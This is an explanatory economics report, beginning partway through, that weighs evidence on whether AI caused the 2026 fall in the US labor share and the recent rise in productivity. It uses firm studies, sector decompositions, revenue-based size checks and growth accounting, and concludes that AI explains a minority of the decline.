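Comparisons can also exaggerate the benefits of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied American firms from 2010 to 2023 and found that AI replaced workers in particular tasks but had little effect on overall employment. They attribute the small overall effect to growth at the firms that adopted AI, which led those firms to need more people.

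To measure adoption, they searched online résumés for employees who had built AI systems. They then used language models to work out what each system did, and compared that with the tasks in each occupation. This identifies which jobs a particular firm's AI could affect, whereas most exposure measures give an occupation the same score at every employer.

Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so Hampole and colleagues looked for a reason to adopt it that was unrelated to a firm's prospects. They used the universities from which each firm had traditionally recruited. If one bank hires mostly from a university that begins to produce many AI specialists, and its competitor does not, adopting AI becomes cheaper for the first bank. On this evidence, AI raised firms' revenue, productivity, profits and employment.

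AI had two opposing effects on an occupation's share of employment within a firm. When the occupation's typical task became one standard deviation (a measure of spread) more exposed to AI, that share fell by about 14.5% over five years. But when exposure became one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%. For example, a chatbot that can handle most of a customer service agent's work reduces the need for agents, while software that only files expense reports frees employees for the rest of their work.

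Hampole and colleagues add up these effects and calculate that, within firms, highly paid, highly exposed occupations lost 3.1% of employment relative to the least exposed ones. When they included the growth of firms that adopted AI, the loss became a slight gain. Employment in occupations with little exposure, such as food preparation, fell relative to other occupations because their employers rarely adopted AI and so grew more slowly.

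Hampole and colleagues estimate how much firms that adopt AI grow relative to other firms in the same industry, which doesn't measure AI's effect on total employment. If an insurer that uses AI gains 100 employees because it wins customers from a competitor that loses 100, the comparison shows strong growth at the adopter, although total employment is unchanged. Their totals also describe each occupation's share of employment. Because those shares always add up to 100%, they can show which occupations' shares rose or fell, but not whether AI raised or lowered the number of jobs.

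*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that employment and sales rose at French firms after they adopted AI between 2017 and 2020, compared with other firms. Employment grew even in occupations that earlier research had classified as replaceable by AI. This is evidence that adopting AI doesn't necessarily mean cutting staff, but some of the growth may have come at competitors' expense.

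Neither result shows what happened to labor's share, even at the adopting firms, because a firm can hire more workers while its value added grows faster than its payroll. Both studies also mostly cover AI from before chatbots became widespread, and those earlier systems did a narrower range of tasks than current ones.

The effects these comparisons leave out can bias their results in either direction. Comparing occupations can exaggerate job losses when workers move from one group of occupations to the other, and comparing firms can exaggerate job gains when customers switch from one group of firms to the other.

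### From task savings to national totals

Some economists avoid comparisons altogether and build the national total from individual tasks. They start with experiments that measure how much time or money AI saves on a task, estimate how many tasks it could help with, and assume how many firms will use it. The calculation often relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth theory. For small improvements in a competitive economy, it gives the gain in TFP as

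*gain in TFP = portion of GDP spent on the affected tasks × cost saving on those tasks*

Suppose AI could help with tasks worth 20% of GDP, firms use it for a quarter of those tasks, and it cuts the cost of the ones it's used for by 15%. The gain is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.75%. The same calculation gives 4.5% if firms use AI for three-quarters of the tasks and save 30%, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions about adoption and savings.

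Daron Acemoglu used this approach in 2024 and concluded that AI would raise TFP by less than 0.7% in total over ten years. *Miracle or Myth*, an OECD working paper, estimates gains of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year over a similar period. That adds up to between 2.5% and 6%, or roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's limit. For labor productivity, the OECD's range is 0.4 to 0.9 points a year.

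The OECD's calculation also models how industries buy from one another and how prices and wages adjust. Such a model includes the missing intercept, but derives it from assumptions rather than observation. The resulting figures are forecasts of what AI would do under certain conditions, so a newspaper that cites them as evidence of AI's current effect has misunderstood them.

Acemoglu's limit now looks too low. He based it on savings from early experiments with language models and on the tasks those models could help with at the time. AI has improved a lot since then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one set of software engineering problems on which AI's success rate rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, and today's systems can complete much longer pieces of work. Both the number of affected tasks and the saving on each should therefore be larger than he assumed.

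Adoption is harder to judge. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey from the spring of 2026, in which 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, as were over 80% of those with 500 or more. These figures include firms that were only experimenting, and just 31% of users, or about one in five firms overall, said they had already seen productivity gains. The forecasts depend on the share of tasks for which firms use AI, but a firm that uses it to draft a few emails counts the same in the survey as one that has reorganized its whole office. The OECD's range is more plausible than Acemoglu's limit given what AI can now do, but the survey does not confirm that firms are on the adoption path that the OECD's range assumes.

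Even an accurate forecast of productivity would not be enough to predict labor's share. In the example with a 0.75% gain, firms use AI for tasks worth 5% of GDP. If workers had done all of those tasks and AI takes them over completely, labor's share falls by 5 points when the elasticity of substitution is 1. If AI only helps workers do the tasks faster, the share does not change.

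## Did AI cause the record lows of 2026?

The US labor share has fallen by about 2.7 percentage points since just before the pandemic. In June 2026, New York Fed researchers writing for Liberty Street Economics put the decline at 1.6 points. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*, an article on their analysis, gave the share in early 2026 as 54.1%, which implies a pre-pandemic level of about 55.7%. By the third quarter of 2026, the share was 53.0%. In the revised data, about 1.8 points of the decline came by the third quarter of 2025, and the other 0.9 came over the following year. Businesses spent far more on AI in that last year than in all the years before it, so AI's role in each period needs to be judged separately.

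### Reasons to suspect AI

The timing of the latest fall fits AI as a cause. Labor's share stayed near 54% from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, then fell a full percentage point in six months. AI sales rose sharply in those months. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, and the growth rates in its securities filing imply a little under $5 billion in the first.

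Profits rose while labor's share fell, as one would expect if the gains from AI were going to shareholders. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports that corporate margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter. According to figures that econjared quotes, hourly wages have grown 3% after inflation since the end of 2019, while profits have grown 50%. Hiring was also weak. In the second quarter, output grew 1.7% while hours worked grew only 0.3%.

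Some economists already see AI's effect in these figures. Neiman, who made the case with Karabarbounis in 2013 that cheaper capital had lowered labor's share, wrote in a column this September that technological change has to be "a leading contender" in explaining the rapid decline of the previous five quarters. He thinks AI, rather than weaker competition, is probably what keeps pushing the share down. He adds that changes in tax law, housing costs and accounting rules cannot explain why the share fell both abroad and inside the largest American companies. That is a fair point about the long decline, but his evidence on the last five quarters is mainly that anyone who has used ChatGPT can see how much work it could soon do, which concerns AI's future effects.

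Garga and Olivei (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, offer better support in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*. They found that labor's share fell in many narrowly defined industries between 2019 and 2025, and that technology played some role. They found less evidence that market power had increased by itself, though new technology may have given some firms more of it. However, their data end before the record lows of 2026, and technology includes the robots, software and warehouse systems that firms were installing before ChatGPT was released.

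In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), Paul Krugman proposes that AI could lower labor's share without replacing anyone, because spending on data centers is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing. A data center employs very few people for the capital it uses, so moving money from factories to data centers reduces the demand for labor. He expects slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment. He also notes that labor's share was falling rapidly before the AI boom.

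Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, is often cited in this debate, but he has mostly described what AI might do later. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) set out two scenarios. In one, competition makes AI a cheap commodity that small firms can use as easily as large ones. In the other, a few AI companies dominate, and most other firms would have poorer access to AI and slower productivity growth. The leaders may pull further ahead because developing AI takes data and computing power on a scale that favors the largest firms, and because AI speeds up the development of better AI.

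In a November speech, he said that under the second scenario, in which a handful of companies win, income will increasingly go to the owners of capital that displaces labor, and labor's share will keep falling (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). He called the past year's decline particularly steep (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026), but he did not blame AI for it. "So far, there has been relatively little displacement of workers by AI," he said (IANS, *US*, 2026).

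### Trends that began before AI

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record margins largely predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and tighter cost control, including less hiring after companies overhired in the pandemic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and other economists at the Federal Reserve Board (2026) similarly found only small and mixed effects of AI on the labor market. They finished most of their analysis in June, when most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

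The history of profits also supports Daco. Corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7% of income after 1980, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), and most of those years came before generative AI. Michael Feroli, a JPMorgan economist whom Phillips quotes, found that the return on capital at nonfinancial corporations settled at a higher level after the pandemic than before it. That shift suggests a cause around the time of the pandemic, whereas an effect of AI should have started near zero in late 2022 and grown.

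Daco thinks AI could hurt labor. He expects new technology to concentrate gains in a few firms at first, as railroads and the dot-com boom did, and he sees no level at which labor's share must stop falling, not even 50%. In the 1990s, cheaper software eventually spread through the economy and wages rose, but he does not promise that AI will spread as fast.

Weak hiring is poor evidence for either side. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, noted that job creation was near zero in 2025, but so was growth in the labor force. With immigration limited, employers may have had few additional people to hire. Hiring may also be recovering. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw mounting evidence in September that the labor market had regained momentum, just as labor's share reached its lowest point.

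The makeup of the latest fall in labor's share also gives reason to doubt that AI caused it. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.5%, barely more than prices. It would have had to rise by 6.2% to keep up with productivity as well. Daco blames oil for the inflation of the spring and summer, and higher energy prices can lower labor's share without AI.

But AI may have contributed to the inflation. Carollo and colleagues found that data center construction had raised the prices of memory chips and other equipment, and that software prices had also risen, perhaps because of new AI features. Together these increases were large enough to show in headline inflation. The third-quarter data also fit labor-saving technology better than the data for the whole year do. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and labor cost per unit of output fell, according to Newsroom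 America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), though one quarter's first estimate is weak evidence.

### The New York Fed's comparison with earlier recessions

The New York Fed researchers concluded that the fall in labor's share since the pandemic was not something new. They gave two reasons, and neither rules out AI as a cause.

One comparison sets the period since 2019 against four earlier business cycles, which began in 1979, 1989, 2000 and 2007. After the pandemic, labor's share jumped, declined modestly and then flattened out, much as it did in the two cycles before 2000. But the earlier cycles are consistent with two opposite forecasts. The share could rebound, as it did in the cycles before 2000, or the loss could be permanent, as it was in the later ones.

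Later data fit the comparison less well. The researchers had figures only through the first quarter of 2026, and the share has since fallen another point instead of staying flat. Jared Bernstein, who writes econjared, also considers it unusual for the share to fall during a long period of low unemployment. The share could still rise if the expansion lasts, but the cycle alone does not explain the drop in mid-2026.

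Their other reason is that the fall took place within industries. They began by adding up how much each of 14 sectors' portions of output had changed, ignoring whether each change was up or down. This index jumped at the start of the pandemic and then settled at a lower level, whereas after the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009 it kept rising. They then divided the change in the payroll share, which here excludes benefits, into two parts. A common version of this calculation is

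*Δs = Σ (average wᵢ × Δsᵢ) + Σ (average sᵢ × Δwᵢ)*

where *s* is the national payroll share, *sᵢ* is the share in sector *i*, and *wᵢ* is that sector's portion of output. The first sum is the change within sectors, and the second is the effect of output moving between them. From 2019 to 2024, as in 1999–2004 and 2007–12, practically the whole decline was in the first sum.

AI would produce the same result. If an insurer replaces claims clerks with AI, the payroll share falls within finance. If an online store uses AI to take customers from ordinary shops, the payroll share falls within retail. The growth of AI companies at the expense of newspapers would also be a change within the information sector. AI would affect the second sum mainly by moving output from one broad sector to another, such as from health care to information. But higher markups, weaker unions and higher energy prices also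 work mostly within sectors, so the result isn't evidence for AI either.

The calculation also stops in 2024. It covers neither the drop in 2026 nor the surge in AI spending, and Garga and Olivei's data add only one more year. The New York Fed researchers did show that the decline looked ordinary before businesses were buying much AI. This supports Daco's view of the first 1.8 points but does not settle the question for the last 0.9.

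### A size check

The cost of AI gives a rough idea of how much labor it could have replaced. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year, which brings the total for the two companies to about $118 billion.

Roytburg puts US GDP at a little over $31 trillion. Nonfarm business produces about 76% of that, or roughly $23.6 trillion, so the two companies' revenue equals 0.5% of nonfarm business output.

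Suppose a firm pays $1 for AI and cuts its wage bill by a larger amount, while its sales and prices stay the same. The fee cancels out in the national total, so only pay changes. For labor's share to fall by one point, pay would have to fall by 1% of output, or $236 billion. With $118 billion spent on AI, each dollar would have to replace $2 of wages.

The same calculation applies to the two parts of the decline. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic's revenue a year earlier was $1.4 billion. At an annual rate, the two companies' combined revenue therefore rose from about $20 billion to $108 billion.

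| Fall in labor's share | Pay that would have to disappear, a year | AI revenue to compare it with, a year | Wages replaced per dollar of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point | $236 billion | $118 billion (latest total) | $2.00 |
| Before the pandemic to Q3 2025, 1.8 points | $425 billion | $20 billion (total in Q3 2025) | about $21 |
| Q3 2025 to Q3 2026, 0.9 points | $212 billion | $88 billion (increase) | $2.40 |

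It is not believable that AI spending overall replaced $21 of wages per dollar, so AI cannot have caused most of the first 1.8 points by replacing workers. Ratios of 2 or 2.4 are possible. A firm replaces $2 of wages with each dollar of AI spending when AI does a task for half of what the workers cost, and the saving may be greater on routine work such as answering simple customer questions.

But the ratio has to hold on average across all revenue, and much of that revenue comes from sales that replace no American worker, such as sales abroad and subscriptions people buy for themselves. Businesses also use AI for purposes other than saving labor. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. Their firms seemed to gain mainly from innovation and extra demand rather than from cutting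 costs.

Assuming that prices stay the same also makes the estimated effect larger. If competition made firms pass on all their savings through lower prices, output in dollars would shrink along with pay, and each dollar of AI would have to replace about $3.10 of wages to lower the share by a point. The effect would also be smaller if the replaced workers found other jobs. If they all earned their old pay elsewhere and added that amount to output, the share would fall by only about half a point at the $2 ratio.

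Lost pay on this scale should be visible. The $236 billion is 1.9% of all pay in nonfarm business, or about 2.5 million jobs at average pay. Economists have not found displacement of that size. ADP's payroll records show a shortfall of young workers, but even if every missing job had been lost to the economy, that would lower labor's share by at most 0.6 points.

### What revenue leaves out

Google, Microsoft and other companies also sell AI, and many firms run free models or build their own. Counting them would raise total AI spending and reduce the wages each dollar has to replace. The two revenue figures are also not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. Axios reported in October that OpenAI's revenue would have been about $70 billion if it had counted those sales in full.

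A larger omission is the profit of the companies that supply the AI boom. OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter, so the record profits are not theirs, but chip designers and cloud companies earn much more. If the boom adds $100 billion a year to those companies' profits and nothing to anyone's pay, output is 0.4% larger and labor's share falls by about 0.2 points, even though nobody has lost a job. These profits can also rise before AI replaces any work, because companies have to build data centers before they can sell AI services. They may therefore explain some of the decline before 2025.

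Much of the spending goes abroad, however. Roytburg cites data compiled by the economist Joseph Politano, in which net imports of large computers, mostly AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion through 2023. An imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to US output.

Those imports allow a rough test of Krugman's mechanism. Suppose the extra $400 billion would otherwise have gone to American builders, and that 70% of it would have become pay. Sending it abroad then lowers both output and pay, and reduces labor's share by about 0.3 points. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the money would not have been invested and some of the builders have found other work. Data centers also need builders, and a manager in Chicago told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing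 would be in recession without data centers.

AI could also hold down pay without replacing anyone. Workers who fear that AI could do their jobs may not ask for raises, and their employers may feel less need to offer them. If this made pay 1% lower throughout nonfarm business, labor's share would fall by about half a percentage point, even if firms spent nothing on AI. This effect might help explain why pay did not keep up with inflation in 2026. Phillips notes that some researchers think AI is already holding down pay, but if it were doing so across the economy, the effect would be hard to distinguish from that of an unexpected rise in oil prices, which also makes wages lag behind prices for a while.

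### How much of the fall AI could explain

If a third of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from American firms that use AI in place of workers, and each of those dollars replaces $2 of wages, labor's share is about 0.3 points lower. Doubling this to account for other vendors and AI that firms build themselves gives almost 0.7 points, slightly more than is consistent with the ADP records. If most of the replaced workers found other jobs, the effect would be nearer 0.2 or 0.3 points. An extra $100 billion to $200 billion of profit at AI's suppliers would lower labor's share by another 0.2 to 0.45 points.

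These assumptions are rough, but they suggest that AI accounts for 0.3 to 1 of the 2.7 percentage points lost since 2019, or about a tenth to a little over a third. For the effect to be larger, AI would have to have weakened workers' bargaining power across the economy, which is possible but has little direct evidence so far. AI is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the fall since the pandemic. If the share had not already fallen before the AI boom, a one-point loss would have left it at about 54.7%, well above the lows of 2026.

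AI is a much more plausible cause of the fall in the last year alone. It could account for a large part of that 0.9-point fall, but so could energy prices, which rose in the same months, and the national figures do not separate the two effects.

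## Has AI raised productivity and GDP?

If AI helps people produce more, labor productivity, or output per hour worked, should rise. US labor productivity has grown unusually fast since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and some economists credit AI. But as with the fall in labor's share, several other changes in those years could each have produced similar figures.

Nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Li (2026) covers a longer period in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Business output per hour grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% during the computer and internet boom of 1996 to 2004. The gain to be explained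 is the difference between 2.5% and 1.5% growth since early 2023, which had raised output per hour by about 3% by mid-2026.

The timing of productivity growth only loosely matches the growth of AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose more than fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but productivity grew more slowly in that year than its average rate since 2023. One year is a short period for such noisy data, and productivity grew strongly in the third quarter. Newsroom America reported that manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% that quarter.

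Some economists already see AI's effects in the national figures. Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser, came to this view by March 2026, after BLS revised its data. Erik Brynjolfsson already held it. Furman found that output per hour was 2.2% above the Congressional Budget Office's forecast from just before the pandemic. A 2.2% gap over six years is real but modest, and AI was in wide use for only part of that time.

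### Counting all software as AI

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues argue in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (2026) that AI has already had a large effect on productivity. Output per hour grew 2% a year from 2017 to 2024, up from 0.8% a year between 2012 and 2017. They attribute half of the 2% growth, and half of the acceleration, to software.

Their method, growth accounting, credits each kind of capital according to the share of income it earns. The bakery's capital earns 30% of its income, so if capital per hour of work grows by 10%, the method credits capital with a 3% rise in output per hour. Whatever growth remains after counting every input is TFP growth. For software, the calculation has two parts:

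*software's contribution = v × g + s × k*

Here *v* is the software industries' share of value added, *g* is their TFP growth, *s* is the share of all income that software capital earns, and *k* is the growth in software capital per hour of work across the economy. A longer version of the paper, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), gives the figures for 2017 to 2024. Software industries produced 6.3% of value added and their TFP grew 5.6% a year, which contributed nearly 0.4 percentage points. Software capital earned 6.9% of income and grew by almost 10% a year per hour of work, which contributed about 0.7 points. The total was roughly 1 point a year, up from 0.4 points in the earlier period.

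The calculation counts all of this software as AI, including payroll programs and booking systems, as well as research on software. Bontadini and colleagues reason that modern AI is mainly a better way to produce software, and that it also speeds up the development of other products. They start the later period in 2017 because that year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But few businesses used such models before late 2022, and even in the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue was less than 0.1% of nonfarm business output. Companies used older kinds of AI for advertising and forecasting, but nobody has separated these from ordinary software.

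Some of the acceleration may also come from a change in measurement. BEA introduced a price index for cloud computing that adjusts for quality improvements, but applied it only from 2016 onward. If this index falls faster than the old one, recorded output in the software industries speeds up just before the later period begins. The change shifted growth between industries without altering GDP, so it cannot explain the national upturn, but it could have increased the part credited to software.

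Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that further research is needed to establish whether AI caused the acceleration. Their result is good evidence that software has become more important to growth. Software capital's share of income also rose by 2 points between the two periods, which could have lowered labor's share unless the gain came at the expense of other capital. But the 1 point is closer to an upper limit on what AI could have contributed through software than to an estimate of what it did contribute.

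### Do industries that use AI grow faster?

The Kansas City Fed ran a more direct test by combining quarterly productivity figures with a Census Bureau survey of how many firms in each industry use AI. From late 2023 to mid-2025, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where AI use was 10 percentage points higher. Differences in AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries.

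Differences in AI use accounted for only 3% of the variation in how much each industry added to the national upturn. The study measured how much each industry's contribution, which depends on its size as well as its growth, had risen since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though AI use was less common in manufacturing. The upturn was also narrow, because when the Kansas City Fed ranked industries by contribution, the bottom 64% of the economy added nothing on balance.

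Neither percentage measures the size of AI's effect. The 3% means that most of the differences between industries had other causes, and it leaves out any gain that AI brought to all industries equally. The 19% may overstate AI's role, because the industries that use it most might have grown quickly anyway. Bass and Leukhina (2025) found in *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery* that productivity tended to grow faster both where AI use was more common and where more workers had degrees, so some of AI's apparent effect could be due to graduates.

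Li allowed for earlier growth by comparing each sector's contribution in 2024–25 with its contribution before the pandemic. Of the four sectors that used AI most, professional services increased its contribution more than other sectors did, but information, finance and education did not. This comparison is a better test of AI's effect than growth rates alone, and it suggests a smaller effect.

Executives' estimates are small too. In the survey by Baslandze and her co-authors, as Imas summarizes it, executives estimated that AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. They expected the effect to roughly double in 2026. Some of that revenue may have come from competitors, but gains of this size are believable and would explain part of the upturn, though not most of it.

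### Working harder

Output per hour can also rise without any new technology. If orders pick up, the bakery's staff may take fewer breaks and the ovens may run for more of the day. The payroll shows the same hours and the accounts show the same ovens, so TFP appears to have improved. Economists call this higher utilization and subtract it:

*adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilization*

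Very little growth is left after this subtraction. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, notes that adjusted TFP grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Labor productivity grew about 2.5%. A later update on the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page shows adjusted TFP falling by 0.42% in the year to the second quarter. Averaging its quarterly figures gives this breakdown:

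| Growth in business output per hour, year to Q2 2026 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher utilization | +1.5 |
| More capital per hour and changes in the workforce | +0.9 |
| Adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
| Total | +2.0 |

A single year of this series is unreliable, however. Adjusted TFP grew at an annual rate of 2.4% in the third quarter of 2025, then fell at a rate of more than 2% in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Businesses' technology did not worsen that abruptly, so much of that swing must be error. Li's average since early 2023 is more informative. It puts adjusted TFP growth at 0.7% a year, slightly faster than the 0.5% from 2005 to 2022 but far slower than the 2% in the boom that began in 1996.

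The adjustment might also remove some of AI's effect. Nobody records effort directly, so economists infer it, mainly from hours per worker. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes a study of 200 employees at an American technology company who saved time with AI, filled it with other work and took fewer breaks. If the adjustment picked up that extra effort, it would treat the effort as utilization. That is reasonable for a measure of technology, because the employees were working harder, but it would leave out part of AI's effect on output.

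Low TFP growth does not contradict Bontadini and colleagues either. Almost two-thirds of their 1 point comes from firms using more software, which growth accounting counts as capital rather than TFP. If AI made workers more productive only because firms bought more software and servers, TFP might not grow.

### Workers kept on after the pandemic

CSIS prefers another explanation, that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. If the bakery had kept ten people to do the work of eight and then let two go, it would bake as many loaves as before, and output per hour would rise by 25%.

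The national data fit this account. Annual growth in labor input was about 1.3 percentage points lower through 2025 than in 2013–19, while output growth hardly changed. AI that replaced workers could have produced the same pattern, so CSIS compared industries and found that those that had slowed most were the ones that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted where growth in hours slowed after 2022 or where productivity accelerated through 2024.

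This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect of AI before 2025. It is weaker for later years, because firms can let surplus workers go only once, and productivity was still growing by more than 2% a year in late 2026. A data error could also create the pattern. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021, it would seem to have kept too many workers that year and shed them later. Low adjusted TFP, which CSIS presents as independent confirmation, partly overlaps with this finding because workers with too little to do are also underused.

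### Remote work and uncounted workers

Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist, credits remote work for the rise in US productivity growth. He told Fortune that productivity growth surged after 2020, just when remote work expanded (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *America's productivity boom started before AI*). *Remote Work's Growth Gift* (Bloom 2024) put remote work at about five times its pre-pandemic level. By Bloom's dates, part of the upturn came before late 2022, so generative AI cannot have caused all of it.

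It is less clear how remote work would raise productivity. Avoiding a commute saves time that employers were not paying for, so it does not by itself raise output per paid hour. If people spend the saved time on unrecorded work, measured productivity rises even though they produce no more per hour actually worked. Remote work may also bring more people into the labor force, but that raises total output rather than output per hour. Remote work jumped in 2020 and then partly receded, so it should have produced a one-time gain, unless firms took years to learn how to use it.

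*Does Working from Home Boost Productivity Growth?* (Fernald, Goode and colleagues, 2024) examined this question across 43 industries. From the end of 2019 to early 2023, productivity grew faster in industries where more of the work could be done remotely. If that share was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 0.5 percentage points faster a year. But those industries had also grown faster before the pandemic. When Fernald and colleagues subtracted each industry's growth from 2006 to 2019, the relationship practically disappeared.

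Their result is also a reason for caution about attributing productivity growth to AI, because many jobs that people can do remotely are also exposed to AI, and the Kansas City Fed's comparison of growth rates did not subtract earlier growth. The result does not rule out Bloom's explanation, because the data end before most of the recent upturn and cannot show a gain that all industries shared.

Immigration may have distorted the count of hours worked. Employers generally include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they report to BLS, but the state unemployment insurance records that BLS later uses to correct those counts omit many of them. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* warns that this could bias productivity estimates. If the corrected data missed 1% of hours but included everything produced in them, output per hour would look 1% too high.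 Productivity growth would be overstated only while the share of hours missed was rising, and nobody has established how much it rose.

### The J-curve

AI might also be doing more than the figures show. An essay from the Economic Innovation Group (2026) describes AI as plausibly the newest general purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, like electricity or the computer. Firms usually have to reorganize their work to benefit from one. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that this reorganization first lowers measured productivity and later raises it, in a J-shaped curve.

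Suppose the bakery's owner and employees spend 5% of their hours preparing recipes and sales records for an AI system that will plan production. If value added falls in proportion to the time spent baking, it drops from $300,000 to $285,000, or from $33.33 to $31.67 an hour. The preparation is valuable, but the accounts do not record it as output. The next year everyone returns to baking, and the AI helps them produce 8% more than they originally did, or $324,000. Measured productivity falls by 5% and then rises by almost 14%, although the real gain is 8%.

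Imas cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that counting such hidden investment in software and computer hardware would raise the level of TFP 15.9% above the official figure. The estimate covers computing in general, so it does not show that firms are making hidden investments in AI on a similar scale.

Bontadini and colleagues expect a smaller J-curve for AI because firms can add it to software they already use, on computers they already own. Steam power needed railways and new factories, and steam-engine production took about 100 years to reach 4% of GDP. Their argument is convincing when a company adds a chatbot to draft emails, but less so when it redesigns all its work around AI agents.

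As people often use it, the J-curve argument is hard to refute. If fast productivity growth shows that AI works, and slow growth shows that firms are still investing in it, no result could count against AI. But the argument does imply a certain amount of hidden investment. To reduce measured growth by one percentage point, such investment has to increase by 1% of output in a single year:

*growth hidden in a year = increase in hidden investment / output*

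In US nonfarm business, 1% of output is roughly the pay of 2.5 million workers. For unmeasured investment to hide one percentage point of growth a year for three years, firms would need the equivalent of about 7.5 million more people working on it by the third year than at the start. The actual number would have to be higher, because the earlier investment would by then be raising measured output.

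Surveys could detect work on that scale. Bontadini and colleagues describe a British survey that asked about 400 firms how much time employees spent organizing data and building databases. The answers implied data investment of around 10% of value added in the market sector, compared with about 4% for software. Hidden investment can therefore be large, but it must keep increasing to hide growth. If repeated surveys found that it wasn't increasing enough, the J-curve could not explain weak productivity. The argument would also be in doubt if firms that finished reorganizing years ago were still no more productive than similar firms that had not adopted AI.

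The 1990s are the usual precedent for an AI boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a period of high productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the estimate was 57% based on labor productivity and 21% based on adjusted TFP. With data only up to 1997, the results were similarly uncertain, although a boom was under way. But CSIS sees an important difference between the two periods. Output growth rose to about 5% a year in the late 1990s, from a norm of about 3%, whereas recent productivity growth has come mainly from slower growth in hours. The precedent is a good reason not to rule out an AI boom, but one case cannot show how often no boom follows such mixed signals.

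### Data centers in the GDP accounts

Spending on data centers can raise GDP even if AI has not yet helped anyone work better. GDP counts what people, businesses and government buy, plus exports, minus imports:

*GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports*

Buying a server from abroad raises investment and imports equally, so GDP does not change. The GDP formula subtracts imports only to remove foreign production already counted in investment, so the subtraction does not mean the purchase makes the country poorer.

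The result is different if some of the work happens in the United States:

| Purchase costing $1 million | Investment | Imports | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server bought directly from abroad | +$1 million | +$1 million | 0 |
| Server that an American company imports for $700,000 and resells | +$1 million | +$700,000 | +$300,000 |
| Building made with American labor and materials | +$1 million | 0 | +$1 million |

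The last row assumes that the builders and materials would otherwise have been idle. If they came from a housing project, GDP would not change.

Annual net imports of computers have risen by about $400 billion since 2023, according to Roytburg. That increase equals 1.3% of GDP. An analyst who counted the servers as investment but forgot to subtract the imports would credit AI with adding that full amount to GDP. Buying the servers actually adds only what American companies add to the import price. This helps explain why GDP grew only 2.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 despite an enormous investment boom.

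A server can add to GDP once it is running. Suppose a data center uses it to sell $400,000 of computing a year to consumers and pays $100,000 for electricity, so its value added is $300,000 a year. Because data centers need few employees, the economy's average output per hour rises even if nobody else becomes more productive. *Higher U.S. Productivity Growth*, a newsletter post by incprodmonitor, suggests that such labor-saving investment may explain more of the recent productivity gain than improvements in office work do. The Kansas City Fed's data are consistent with this explanation, because they show the information sector's contribution to productivity growth shifting toward data processing and hosting. However, that category also includes ordinary cloud services.

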